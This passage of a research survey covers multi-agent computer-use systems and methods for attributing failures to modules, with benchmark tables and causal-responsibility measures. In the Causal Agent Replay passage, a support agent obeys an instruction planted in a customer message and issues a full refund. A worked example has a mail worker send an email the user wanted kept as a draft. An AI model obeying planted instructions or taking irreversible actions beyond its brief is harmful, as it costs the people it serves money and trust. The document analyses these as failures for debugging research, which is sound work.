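Another limitation is that Koh and colleagues tested MACU only with Qwen workers in their main runs, though they expect it to help stronger workers too. On its own, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 72.7% on OSWorld, far above the 48.5% it reached as a manager of Qwen workers. Someone who could afford to run Opus throughout would therefore do better on OSWorld without MACU.

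### How much replanning matters

In a smaller experiment on 36 OSWorld tasks, Koh and colleagues varied the replanning budget. Opus was the manager, and the worker was an even smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. A budget of 0 meant no planning, and a budget of 1 let the manager write a plan but not change it.

| Replanning budget | Success rate | Tasks completed, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 9 |
| 1 | 27.8% | 10 |
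| 5 | 47.2% | 17 |
| 10 | 58.3% | 21 |

Each of the 36 tasks is worth 2.8 percentage points, so a fixed plan completed only one more task than no plan. That is no evidence that the fixed plan helped. The rise from 10 to 21 tasks when the manager could revise the plan is too large to attribute to chance. The difference of four tasks between budgets of 5 and 10 is less convincing.

Koh and colleagues treat the manager's first plan as a best guess, because the manager writes it before any worker has run into blocked sites or missing fonts. If the manager can't revise a wrong guess, the workers will carry it out anyway. But frequent revision doesn't guarantee that a manager will help. Agent S2 updated its plan after each subgoal, and its success rate still rose when its developers removed the manager. Its worker ran on GPT-5, which may have benefited less from a manager than a small Qwen model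 did.

A comparison of managers used the same 36 tasks, with Qwen3.5-4B as the worker throughout. The worker alone succeeded on 25.0% of tasks. Adding a manager raised success to between 33.3% with GPT-5.4-mini and 58.3% with Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 52.8%, GPT-5.4 reached 44.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-27B each reached 41.7%. The choice of manager matters, since the worker completed nine more tasks with the best manager than with the worst. The order in the middle means little, because GPT-5.4 was only one task ahead of the three models tied below it.

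Results on the 36 tasks also seem to overstate MACU's gain on OSWorld as a whole. With Qwen3.6-27B as the worker, MACU outperformed the single agent by 19.5 points on this subset but by 4.7 points on the full benchmark. The subset is better evidence that replanning helps than of how much it helps on a typical task.

### Choosing between the screen and code

Choosing which worker does a task can also mean choosing the method. A script fills forty spreadsheet cells faster than clicking, but it can do little with a booking site built for people, so a worker usually has to use the screen there.

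In *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a planner called the orchestrator assigns each subtask to either a programmer, which works in code, or an operator, which works on the screen. The programmer returns a written summary, and the operator returns a final screenshot with a description. The system then clears the worker's memory. Song and colleagues tested versions with one or both workers on OSWorld.

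| Version | Office programs | Everyday programs | Several programs | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 40.9% | 16.2% | 29.6% | 35.7% |
| Screen only | 43.5% | 58.8% | 35.7% | 50.7% |
| Both | 64.8% | 66.5% | 47.9% | 60.8% |

Office tasks gained most from having both workers. Neither worker alone completed more than 44% of them, so many of the tasks the full system completed must have required choosing correctly between code and the screen, or using both. As with Agent S3, the experiment doesn't show that code needs a separate module.

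On these tasks, the choice of model for the orchestrator, which assigns the work, mattered more than the choice for the programmer, which writes the code. With OpenAI's small o4-mini model in both roles, the system completed 43.4% of tasks. Replacing only the orchestrator with the stronger o3 raised this to 60.8%. When Song and colleagues upgraded the programmer to o3 as well, the result was 58.7%, so the stronger programmer brought no gain.

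In Microsoft's *UFO* (2024), a module called the HostAgent picks the application. *UFO2* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends this design so that the HostAgent splits the request into subtasks and assigns each one to a worker that specialises in a program such as Excel or Outlook. The worker chooses between a click and a direct command to the program as it goes along, as the worker in Agent S3 does. It can therefore look at the program before deciding, whereas CoAct-1's orchestrator chooses before the worker begins. However, the UFO2 worker has to know both methods. According to *UFO3* (2025), control returns to the HostAgent whenever a worker finishes or fails, and the HostAgent can then retry, replan or move on.

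Unlike MACU, UFO2 also has its modules write observations and results to a blackboard, a common record that every worker can read. The spreadsheet worker could find a phone number there even if the HostAgent had left it out of its instruction, but only if a module had recorded the number and the worker decided to check the blackboard. Modules can add to the blackboard but can't delete from it, so a worker may find an old value next to a newer one and have to work out which is current.

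Marreed, Oved and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enterprise-Ready Computer Using Generalist Agent*, describe how IBM arrived at a similar division. Their first web agent used a single loop and struggled to carry data between sites, copy and paste, and work through lists. They then had one module make the overall plan and track progress, and left the individual steps to other modules. They report a significant improvement, but they tested successive versions on different samples of tasks, so their figures do not show how much the division itself contributed.

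### Stale screens and missing information

Switching between code and the screen can leave the agent with out-of-date screenshots. If the programmer changes a spreadsheet file while the spreadsheet program has it open, the window keeps displaying the old contents, so even a new screenshot is out of date. Song and colleagues tell their orchestrator to have the operator reopen any file that the programmer has changed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tell Agent S3's worker to close and reopen the whole application, because reloading the file is not enough.

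The checklist from Agent S3's coding module can help with this. An entry might be to open a report and confirm that it has twelve new rows. But the checklist doesn't always work. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed 12 cases in which a judging model had picked the wrong run, and traced four to handoffs between code and screen, including runs in which the worker overwrote correct changes. They looked only at the judge's mistakes, so we can't tell from their review how often such handoffs fail.

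Even a current screenshot can leave out an error. Song and colleagues give the example of an operator that types a wrong value into a cell, scrolls down and stops. The orchestrator receives only the final screenshot, in which the wrong cell is no longer visible. In the restaurant task, a mistake in the first row could be missed in the same way once the worker scrolled to the tenth. Orchestrators can also pass errors to operators. CoAct-1's orchestrator sometimes guessed what an unopened website would contain and told the operator to use things that weren't there.

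*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a wider classification, called MAST, based on records of failed runs. Six of its 14 failure types concern breakdowns between agents: an agent may restart a conversation and lose what it had established, fail to ask for clarification, drift from the task, withhold information, ignore what another agent told it, or act against its own reasoning. The systems studied mainly write software or solve problems in text, and none are computer-use agents, so the reported frequencies may not carry over.

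The types are still useful. A manager that leaves out "draft, do not send" withholds information, though not on purpose. A worker that overwrites the coding module's changes ignores another module's input. But MAST has no type for a window that displays an old version of a file. The worker can go wrong because its screen is out of date, even if both modules reported all the information they had and took account of each other's messages.

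### When every module follows its instruction

Suppose a system like MACU runs the restaurant task. The manager asks one worker to find five restaurants in the streets north of the office, with all four details for each, and asks a second to do the same for the streets to the south. It asks a third to put the results in a spreadsheet and gives a fourth this instruction: "Open the mail program, write a short email to Ana, attach restaurants.xlsx and complete the email."

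The two research workers each return five restaurants with correct details. The third worker enters all ten rows and saves the file. The manager puts the file in the pool and attaches it to the fourth subtask. The fourth worker writes the email, attaches the sheet and clicks Send, which is a reasonable way to "complete the email". Every worker has followed its instruction, but the user wanted a draft and the email has been sent, because the manager left out "draft, do not send".

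The policy formula from the first section helps to locate the loss. The user supplied a goal $g$ and constraints $c$, but worker $i$ chooses its actions from

$$\pi_i(a_t \mid h_t^i, o_t^i, g_i, c_i)$$

where $h_t^i$ and $o_t^i$ are the worker's own history and screen, and the manager wrote both the subgoal $g_i$ and the constraints $c_i$. For the fourth worker, $c_i$ is empty. Better clicking would not have helped, and neither would a longer memory, because the constraint was never in that worker's context. A check of the worker's result against its own instruction would also have passed.

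The manager sees the original request each time it considers a new plan, so it could correct the fourth instruction after the spreadsheet worker finishes. But under its prompt, it should change the plan only if that would be a real improvement, and nothing in the spreadsheet worker's report concerns the email. The manager sees the request again when it writes the final answer, but by then Ana has the email. It can report the mistake, but it cannot undo it by adding another subtask. Losing a constraint on an irreversible action is therefore much worse than losing a phone number, which another worker could look up. Whether the worker should also have stopped before sending is a separate question.

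The simplest remedy is to pass on the user's own words. Agent S3's worker is instructed to do this when it gives a whole task to the coding module, and MACU's manager strongly prefers to do it when one worker can do a short task alone. Once the manager divides the task, copying the full request can cause confusion. A research worker assigned five restaurants may read "find ten restaurants" and look for all ten, or start on the spreadsheet, which isn't part of its subtask. It would be better to write a separate instruction for each worker and attach the user's constraints word for word, marked as limits rather than extra work. MACU's subtasks have no separate field for constraints, but adding one would be easy and would take only a few words per worker.

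That would have prevented the email from going out, but it would not preserve every constraint. Suppose one restaurant has entrances on both sides of the office, and both research workers include it. Each has found five restaurants, as instructed, but the sheet has only nine different ones. Including the words "ten different restaurants" in both workers' instructions would not help, because neither can see the other's list. To check a constraint that applies to several workers' combined results, a module must receive all of those results. Here the spreadsheet worker could do this, if the manager tells it to look for duplicates and report any it finds. The manager could then add a search for a tenth restaurant.

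## What it means for a module to be responsible for a failure

Asking which module is responsible for the email that Ana should not have received can mean asking where the failure appeared, where it began, what would have prevented it, or what to change now. The failure appeared when the worker clicked Send. It began earlier, when the manager wrote "complete the email" and left out the user's constraint. Several changes would have prevented it, including a fuller instruction or a worker that asked before sending. The developer fixing the system may decide to change something else, such as the software that passes instructions to workers.

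### Where a failure shows and where it began

Chen and colleagues distinguish the origin of a failure from its manifestation, the point where it becomes visible. One of their examples is a misleading click, which may result from poor training in locating things on the screen, an unsafe permission granted at release, weak error recovery during the run, or an update that broke something. The click looks the same in all four cases, but each cause needs a different repair, probably by different people.

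One rule is to assign a problem to the earliest stage at which it entered the system or someone could have constrained it. This tends to shift responsibility towards the designers, because almost any mistake could have been constrained earlier. If a web page tricks an agent into sending an email, the trick happens during the run, but the designers could have withheld permission to send email when they released the agent.

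*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the origin of a failure within a single run. Its annotators start from the failed result and work back to the earliest step that introduces a new error, skipping steps that only inherit one. If the web worker misreads a phone number and the spreadsheet worker types it in, only the web worker's step counts as the origin. They traced 204 failed OSWorld runs this way and placed 110 of the origins in reasoning and control, which covers choosing a plan, keeping to it and revising it. The others were mostly misread screens, badly aimed actions and faults in the environment. These categories describe kinds of mistake, which need not match separate modules.

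A failure sometimes originates in something the developer can't correct. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Shah argues against blaming the step that issued the refund, since it only carried out a decision made one step earlier. The failure could be traced further back to the message, but the developer can't control what strangers write, so the agent's decision to obey the message is the earliest thing the developer can change.

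### The decisive step and the earliest inevitable step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define responsibility by what a correction would have changed. Let $\tau$ be the record of a run, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose module $i$ made a mistake at step $t$. Replace that action with a correct one, keep the earlier steps as they were, and call the resulting run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if

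$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

A run can contain several decisive mistakes, so Zhang, Yin and colleagues call the earliest one the decisive step and hold the module that acted there responsible. In the email example, either a correct instruction from the manager or a correct click by the worker would have prevented the failure. The instruction came first, so the manager is responsible.

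The definition is unclear about what happens after the correction. According to the paper, the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this corrects every later mistake too, so the first mistake in a run is always decisive, however trivial. A worker that opened the wrong browser tab and closed it at once would be responsible for an email wrongly sent eighty steps later. Zhang, Yin and colleagues are unlikely to intend this, since they point out that not every mistake leads to failure.

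On a narrower reading, the system carries on from the corrected step, but then some failures have no decisive step. If the planner leaves out one restaurant and the grounder later puts a phone number in the wrong row, correcting either mistake alone still leaves the sheet wrong.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return instead. Let $\mathcal{T}_{\le t}$ be the run up to step $t$, and let $\mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t})$ be the set of ways the system could continue from there. The function $\Omega$ is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one, and $\oplus$ joins the first part of a run to a continuation. The failure step is

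$$t^* = \min\{\, t : \Omega(\mathcal{T}_{\le t} \oplus \mathcal{T}') = 0 \ \text{ for every } \mathcal{T}' \in \mathcal{C}(\mathcal{T}_{\le t}) \,\}$$

The module responsible for a failure is the one that acted at the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. In the email example, this is the mail worker, because it could still have saved a draft until it clicked Send.

The same failure therefore belongs to the manager under one definition and to the worker under the other. Both definitions can help a developer. Correcting the decisive step deals with the problem near its source, while the earliest inevitable step marks the last moment when a safeguard could have worked, so a confirmation box would belong just before Send.

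### What randomness does to both definitions

Language models usually pick each word at random from a range of likely ones, so an agent can take different actions from the same point. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) reran 536 failed multi-agent runs with the model's temperature, which controls this randomness, set to zero. Even so, a full rerun produced the same failure only 67.97% of the time. Most of the other reruns must have failed in a different way, because no method that restarted the whole task repaired more than 6.90% of the failures within three attempts.

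With this much variation, almost no failure is inevitable before the run ends. If the spreadsheet contains a wrong phone number, the agent always has a small chance of revisiting the website and correcting it. Applied strictly, the formula therefore selects either an irreversible action, such as clicking Send, or the last step of the run, when the agent declares the task finished.

The formula goes wrong in the opposite direction when a module always makes the same mistake. Suppose the grounder can never find the button for attaching a file, and there is no other way to attach one. Then every continuation fails, even from the beginning of the task, so the formula selects step 1, whichever module acted there.

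One could replace strict inevitability with a probability, and count a failure as practically inevitable once the chance of success falls below some threshold. The module whose step takes it below the threshold is then responsible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of success is 70% after the manager's first plan, 20% after the manager writes the mail instruction without the constraint, 15% after the worker writes the message, and zero after the worker clicks Send. The manager is responsible if the threshold is 50%, but the worker is responsible if it is 10%. There is no obvious reason to prefer either threshold, and on a hard task the chance may be below 50% before any module has acted.

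Choosing the step with the largest drop in the chance of success needs no threshold, and here it selects the manager's instruction. But a drop only shows that a step went worse than it usually does in the same system, so this method misses habitual mistakes. If a grounder always picks the wrong row, the chance of success is already low before it acts, so its mistake causes no drop.

The definition of a decisive step also has to allow for luck, because a run that succeeds after a correction might have succeeded anyway if the agent had tried again from the same point. *CUADebug* reports a test in which an agent restarted 144 failed runs just before the step that annotators had marked as the origin of the failure. It completed 13.89% of the tasks without a diagnosis and 31.94% with the annotators' diagnosis. The diagnosis helped, but some of those successes would have happened without it, and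 about two thirds of the runs still failed. It would be more accurate to call a step decisive when correcting it raises the chance of success more than retrying it does.

Randomness also makes the earliest step a doubtful choice if the test repeats steps rather than correcting them. Repeating an early, irrelevant step also reruns everything after it, so the outcome may change by chance and the step can seem to matter when it doesn't. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome. In the email example, this is the worker's decision to send if the worker would sometimes have saved a draft instead, and the manager's instruction if the worker would always have sent the email.

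### But-for causes and degrees of responsibility

The simplest test of causation asks whether the failure would have happened but for a particular mistake. It works well when there is one mistake. With two, the answer depends on how they combine:

- **(a) Either error alone causes failure.** The planner leaves out the tenth restaurant, and the grounder puts one phone number in the wrong row. The sheet would be wrong with just one of these errors.
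- **(b) Failure needs both errors.** The planner opens an old template with two columns headed "Phone", and the grounder picks the wrong one. The current template has only one such column, so the grounder would have got it right there. The old template would also have been fine if the grounder had picked the right column.

In (b), both errors are but-for causes, since correcting either one would have prevented the failure. In (a), neither is, because either error alone would have made the sheet wrong. It would still be odd to conclude that nothing caused the failure.

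Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by asking how much else would have to change before the outcome depended on a given cause. They define the degree of responsibility as

$$\frac{1}{1+k}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of such changes. Something that is not a cause at all has a degree of 0. Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, one person voting differently makes no difference. But if five of the others had switched, the result would have been 6–5 and that person's vote would have decided it. So $k = 5$, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, each of the six has a degree of 1.

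In (a), the outcome would depend on the planner's error if the grounder's error were corrected first. That correction is one change, so the planner's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and the grounder's is 1/2 for the same reason. In (b), the outcome already depends on each error, so each module's degree of responsibility is 1.

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility. But it may seem unfair in some cases. A planner that leaves out a restaurant has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the grounder does its job and 1/2 if the grounder also makes a fatal mistake, although the planner's work is equally bad in both runs. This is because the measure describes how closely the outcome depended on a module, not how well the module performed.

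The degree of responsibility is useful for finding weak points. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to assess fault tolerance, a system's ability to survive the failure of a component. For this, the designer looks at responsibility for success. If a successful run would have failed without the grounder's correct click, the grounder has a degree of responsibility of 1 for that success, and the designer may want a second check there.

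### Shapley values and minimal repair sets

Degrees of responsibility don't add up to a fixed total. In (b) they add up to 2, which is awkward for anyone who wants to divide one failure between two modules. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, does divide it. Correct the modules one at a time and note how much each correction adds to the chance of success. Then repeat this for every possible order and take each module's average:

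$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ modules, and $v(S)$ is the chance of success after correcting the modules in $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the modules in $S$ come before module $i$.

A planner and a grounder can be corrected in only two orders. In (a), the first correction has no effect and the second restores success. Each module is corrected second in one of the orders, so each gets 1/2 of the responsibility. In (b), the first correction restores success and the second adds nothing. Each module is corrected first in one of the orders, so each again gets 1/2.

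Shah explains why averaging is needed in a case like (b). Correcting one error has an effect of 1 if the other remains, so testing the two separately gives a total of 2. It has no effect if the other has already been corrected, which gives a total of 0. The Shapley values add up to 1. But because each module's value is 1/2 in both cases, a developer can't use them to decide whether to correct one module or two.

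A list of minimal repair sets can distinguish (a) from (b). A minimal repair set is a group of corrections that restores success only if all of them are made. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes listing all such sets up to a chosen size. The list for (a) has one set containing both corrections, while the list for (b) has two sets of one correction each.

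| Measure | (a) Either error alone causes failure | (b) Failure needs both errors |
|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | Neither error | Both errors |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Minimal repair sets | {planner, grounder} | {planner} and {grounder} |

The literature uses confusingly similar names for these cases. Li and colleagues call (a) "Joint-AND" because success requires both repairs, whereas Shah calls (b) an "AND-failure" because failure requires both errors.

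Li and colleagues also show that a developer who uses Shapley values to choose repairs may make unnecessary ones. In 90 simulated failures, correcting the two events with the highest values always restored success, but in two thirds of the cases one of the two corrections was not needed. This was partly because the method always returned two events, even when one was enough.

Shapley values are better suited to comparing modules, such as when a team wants to know which one contributes most across hundreds of failures. They can also reveal differences that degrees of responsibility do not. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) discusses an example that applies easily to modules. Suppose the developer can restore success only by correcting the verifier together with either the planner or the grounder. All three modules then have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, even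 though the verifier belongs to both repair sets. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the verifier and 1/6 each for the planner and the grounder. However, the paper notes that degrees of responsibility are meant to be comparable between systems, whereas its Shapley-based value only compares participants within one system.

### A worked example with three modules

Real corrections rarely guarantee success. Suppose a developer takes a failed task, corrects the planner (P), the grounder (G), the verifier (V) or some combination, and runs the task many times with each. These success rates are invented:

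| Corrected | None | P | G | V | P, G | P, V | G, V | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

There are six orders in which to correct three modules. If the planner comes first, it adds 0.6. If the grounder comes next, it raises the rate from 0.6 to 0.9 and so adds 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for the verifier. The other orders work in the same way:

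| Order | P adds | G adds | V adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, G, V | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| P, V, G | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| G, P, V | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| G, V, P | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| V, P, G | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| V, G, P | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | **0.4** | **0.4** | **0.2** |

The Shapley shares are therefore 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. They add up to 1.0, the difference between correcting nothing and correcting everything. The gain from repairing a module can differ from its share because it depends on which other modules already work. Correcting the planner adds 0.6 if it is the only repair and 0.2 if the other two modules already work. The success rates are therefore a better guide than the shares for a developer deciding what to repair next.

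To list minimal repair sets, the developer first has to decide what success rate is good enough. That choice changes the answer considerably:

| Required success rate | Minimal repair sets | Degree of responsibility (P, G, V) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | {P} and {G} | 1, 1, 0 |
| 80% | {P, G}, {P, V} and {G, V} | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 90% | {P, G} | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 100% | {P, G, V} | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

A small change in the target can change which modules are responsible. For example, the verifier has no responsibility if the target is 60% or 90%, but as much as the other modules if it is 80% or 100%. Its Shapley share is 0.2 in every case, because that calculation doesn't use a target. Anyone who reports a repair set for an agent that behaves randomly should therefore also report the target.

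In practice, the developer must also estimate the success rates by rerunning the agent with different parts corrected, which is expensive and has other problems.

### A verifier that misses another module's mistake

Suppose the grounder puts a phone number in the wrong row and the verifier approves the sheet. The verifier didn't introduce the error, but catching it would have prevented the failure. In causal terms, this is case (b) because the failure required both the wrong row and the missed check. Each module has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2. The grounder's step is the decisive one because it came first.

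*Seeing the Whole Elephant* assigns this kind of failure to the verifier. If a later module has the explicit job of catching a mistake, the paper's annotators count the run as recoverable until that module fails to catch it. This rule goes beyond the formula for the earliest inevitable step, which does not account for roles. Strictly speaking, the run is still recoverable after the verifier's mistake, because another module might happen to notice the wrong row.

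Responsibility has to depend partly on the modules' roles. Otherwise, every module that could have noticed the wrong row would be responsible for missing it, including the mail worker that only attached the file. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, refines the definition of causation to account for what is normal, which is known to affect people's judgements about causes. On this approach, the verifier's failure to flag the wrong row stands out as a cause because the verifier normally checks the sheet, whereas nobody expects the mail worker to check phone numbers.

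A module is responsible for failing at its role only if it has the information to perform that role. If the verifier can only compare the email with the worker's instruction, approving the sent email is not a failure on its part.

Assigning the whole failure to the verifier also means that, in a system that checks everything, the grounder could put numbers in the wrong row every day and never be responsible for a failed task. The developer would keep improving the verifier while the grounder kept making errors for it to catch. It is therefore better to record both the original error and the missed check, even if only one is listed as the cause.

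### An instruction that a module reasonably misreads

The mail worker took "complete the email" as an instruction to send it, which was wrong but reasonable. Either a different click by the worker or a clearer instruction from the manager would have prevented the failure, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Yet most people would say the manager was more at fault.

Chockler and Halpern call their separate measure for this the degree of blame. It is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected before acting, given what they knew. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because each knew there was a one in ten chance that he would fire the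 fatal shot.

In the email example, suppose a reader of "complete the email" would see a 10% chance that the user only wanted a draft. If the user did want a draft, clicking Send would have a degree of responsibility of 1 for the failure. The worker's degree of blame is therefore 0.1. The manager could see the words "draft, do not send". If it should have expected a worker told to "complete the email" to send it 60% of the time, its degree of blame is 0.6. These numbers are also invented, but the difference between them matches the intuition that the manager was more at fault.

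It is hard to say what a language model knows, but Chockler and Halpern also allow blame to be judged by what someone should have known. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. He is not to blame relative to what he actually knew. A lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented, so the doctor should have known about it and measured the patient's blood pressure.

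This standard is easier to apply to modules than to doctors, because a complete trace contains everything a module received. The mail worker never received the user's constraint, but it had the information that sending an email is irreversible. A designer might reasonably expect it to check before taking an irreversible action on an ambiguous instruction. By that standard, its degree of blame would be higher than 0.1.

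Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the available alternatives out of their definition of blame. Both matter in ethics, so blame in this sense is not a moral judgement. The measure mainly helps a developer choose between repairs. A module with high responsibility and low blame probably needs better information, and retraining it may do little good.

### A fault in the interface between modules

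In MACU, Koh and colleagues' system, the software logs a warning when a file is missing, but the worker never receives it. This is a realistic example of a design fault. Suppose the manager mistypes the name of the spreadsheet, and the mail worker prepares an email to Ana with nothing attached. Suppose also that if the worker had received the warning, it would have reported it, and the manager would then have corrected the name.

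If the candidates are only the modules, and the worker did as well as it could, the manager's Shapley value is 1. If the interface is also a candidate, the manager and the interface get 1/2 each for the same run, because the failure needed both the typing error and the hidden warning. All of these measures divide responsibility only among the listed candidates, so leaving out the interface shifts its share to the modules.

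A developer would probably do best to repair the interface. Passing on the warning would help with every mistyped or missing file, whichever model acts as manager, while a better prompt might only make typing errors rarer. Responsibility for fixing a failure therefore doesn't have to follow the causal shares, because it also depends on how much work each repair takes and how many future failures it would prevent.

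*CUADebug* has a category for failures in which the environment, a tool or the benchmark prevented an agent from making progress it could otherwise have made. This category is useful because some recorded failures may be scoring errors, like those Dong and colleagues found in OSWorld-Verified, for which no module was responsible. By contrast, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* requires its annotators to identify a responsible component in every failed run, although it also notes that many failures stem from the design of the whole system and that correcting one step may not be enough.

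### Whether to name one culprit

A developer who attributes a failure to one module and one step knows where to start, can make one change and can test whether it helped. With one module named per failure, a team can also count the failures each module caused without counting any twice. Researchers can score an automatic attribution method by comparing its answer with a human label, which is why Zhang, Yin and colleagues asked three experts to agree on a single module and step for each of 184 failures.

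The experts found this difficult. They marked 15% to 30% of their own annotations as uncertain, and several modules had often made mistakes in the same run. They then discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed. Some of the final labels, though they look definite, therefore came from discussions between experts who had initially disagreed about the failure.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that several attributions can be valid at once. In its example, one analyst thinks the system should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was acceptable to begin by writing code, so they disagree about which step was the mistake. For the study, three experts marked every step that they thought contributed to the failure in 289 runs, and they differed in up to about 60% of cases. The paper ranks the steps by how many experts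 marked them, without forcing the experts to agree, so that a developer can start with the steps that all three chose.

Disagreement was less common in *CUADebug*, where two annotators chose the same step in 85.8% of cases before discussing them. They were looking only for the earliest new error, which is a narrower question than finding every step that contributed. They also seem to have been checking suggestions from an automatic debugger, which may have made their answers more alike.

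Naming a single module would not be enough even if experts agreed completely. When a failure occurs only if both errors are present, as with the old template, naming one module does little harm because correcting either error prevents the failure. When either error alone causes failure, a developer who is told only about the planner will fix the planner, run the task again and get another wrong sheet. The developer may then conclude the diagnosis was mistaken and undo a repair the system needed.

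## Finding the responsible module from the record of a run

A developer needs evidence to apply any of these definitions to a real failure. The trace is the easiest evidence to get, because reading it requires no further runs. For the email to Ana, a developer could compare the manager's instruction with the user's request in a minute. But a run on OSWorld 2.0 can contain more than 300 tool calls and many screenshots, so researchers have tried using language models, which they call judges, to read traces.

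The usual starting point is Who&When, a set of 184 labelled failures that Zhang, Yin and colleagues published in May 2025. Of these runs, 126 come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of modules for each task, and 58 come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team. The set covers 127 systems if each CaptainAgent team is counted separately. The best method for naming the responsible module was right in 53.5% of runs, and the best method for naming the decisive step was right in 14.2%.

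### Ways of reading a trace

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways for a judge to read the trace. In the first, the judge reads the whole trace at once and names a module and a step in a single answer. It can compare distant steps but has a lot to read. In the second, the judge reads step by step and decides after each step whether the decisive mistake has just occurred. In the restaurant task, it might stop at a wrong browser tab because it has not yet reached the step where the worker closes it. In the third, a binary search, the judge decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on until one step is left. A trace of 32 steps takes five such decisions, and one wrong decision leads the search to the wrong step. If the judge were right 80% of the time (an invented figure), it would get all five right only 33% of the time ($0.8^5$).

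A judge can also use tools to search the trace and open selected steps. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* compares this method with the others on the TraceElephant benchmark, which has 220 failed runs by CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single-agent programming system whose planning and tool-use parts count as components.

| Way of reading | Right module | Right step |
|---|---|---|
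| All at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| Step by step | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Binary search | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Search with tools | 65.9% | 30.3% |

Traces from the two multi-agent systems average between 20 and 30 model calls, so a random guess would find the right step perhaps 4% of the time. The judges do much better, but the best still names the wrong step in about seven runs out of ten. Searching the trace with tools beat reading it all at once by only a few runs. Searching should matter more when a trace is too long for the judge's context. *SAFARI* addresses this problem by giving the judge tools to read and search segments of the trace.

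In these tests, the judge knew the correct answer to the task. Without the answer, the tool-using judge's accuracy fell to 59.1% for modules and 26.1% for steps. But *AgenTracer* (2025) reports some cases in which a judge did worse with the answer. On the Magentic-One part of Who&When, Qwen3-Coder scored 51.7% with the answer and 60.4% without it. The difference is five runs, so it may be due to chance.

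The timing of the mistake within the run seems to matter more. On Magentic-One, judges found 52% of the decisive steps that came late in a run, 19% of those in the middle and 8% of those that came early. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that a late mistake often leaves direct evidence, such as two web pages that contradict each other, while a badly divided task causes no visible trouble until much later. Judges are therefore weakest at finding the mistakes a manager makes when it first hands out the work, and most of Magentic-One's failures began early.

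### What a trace has to contain

The logs in Who&When record each module's outputs but not its inputs. Suppose the log of the restaurant task contains the instruction "complete the email" and the worker's click on Send. A reader can't tell whether the worker had the user's original request in its context and didn't follow "draft, do not send", or whether the manager didn't pass on that constraint. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

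For each step, TraceElephant records everything the module received, what it wrote, and the calls it made to tools along with their results. For the run as a whole, it records the task, each module's prompt and tools, and the design and code of the system. Chen, Wang and colleagues removed parts of this record and tested the tool-using judge again:

| What the judge could read | Right module | Right step |
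|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without information about the whole run | 57% | 23% |
| Without the modules' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The reported 76% gain in step accuracy from using the full trace is relative, and the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. That is still large for a change that requires only extra storage. Yet newer methods do not always use the extra information. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), for example, tests on TraceElephant but discards the recorded inputs to match the format of Who&When.

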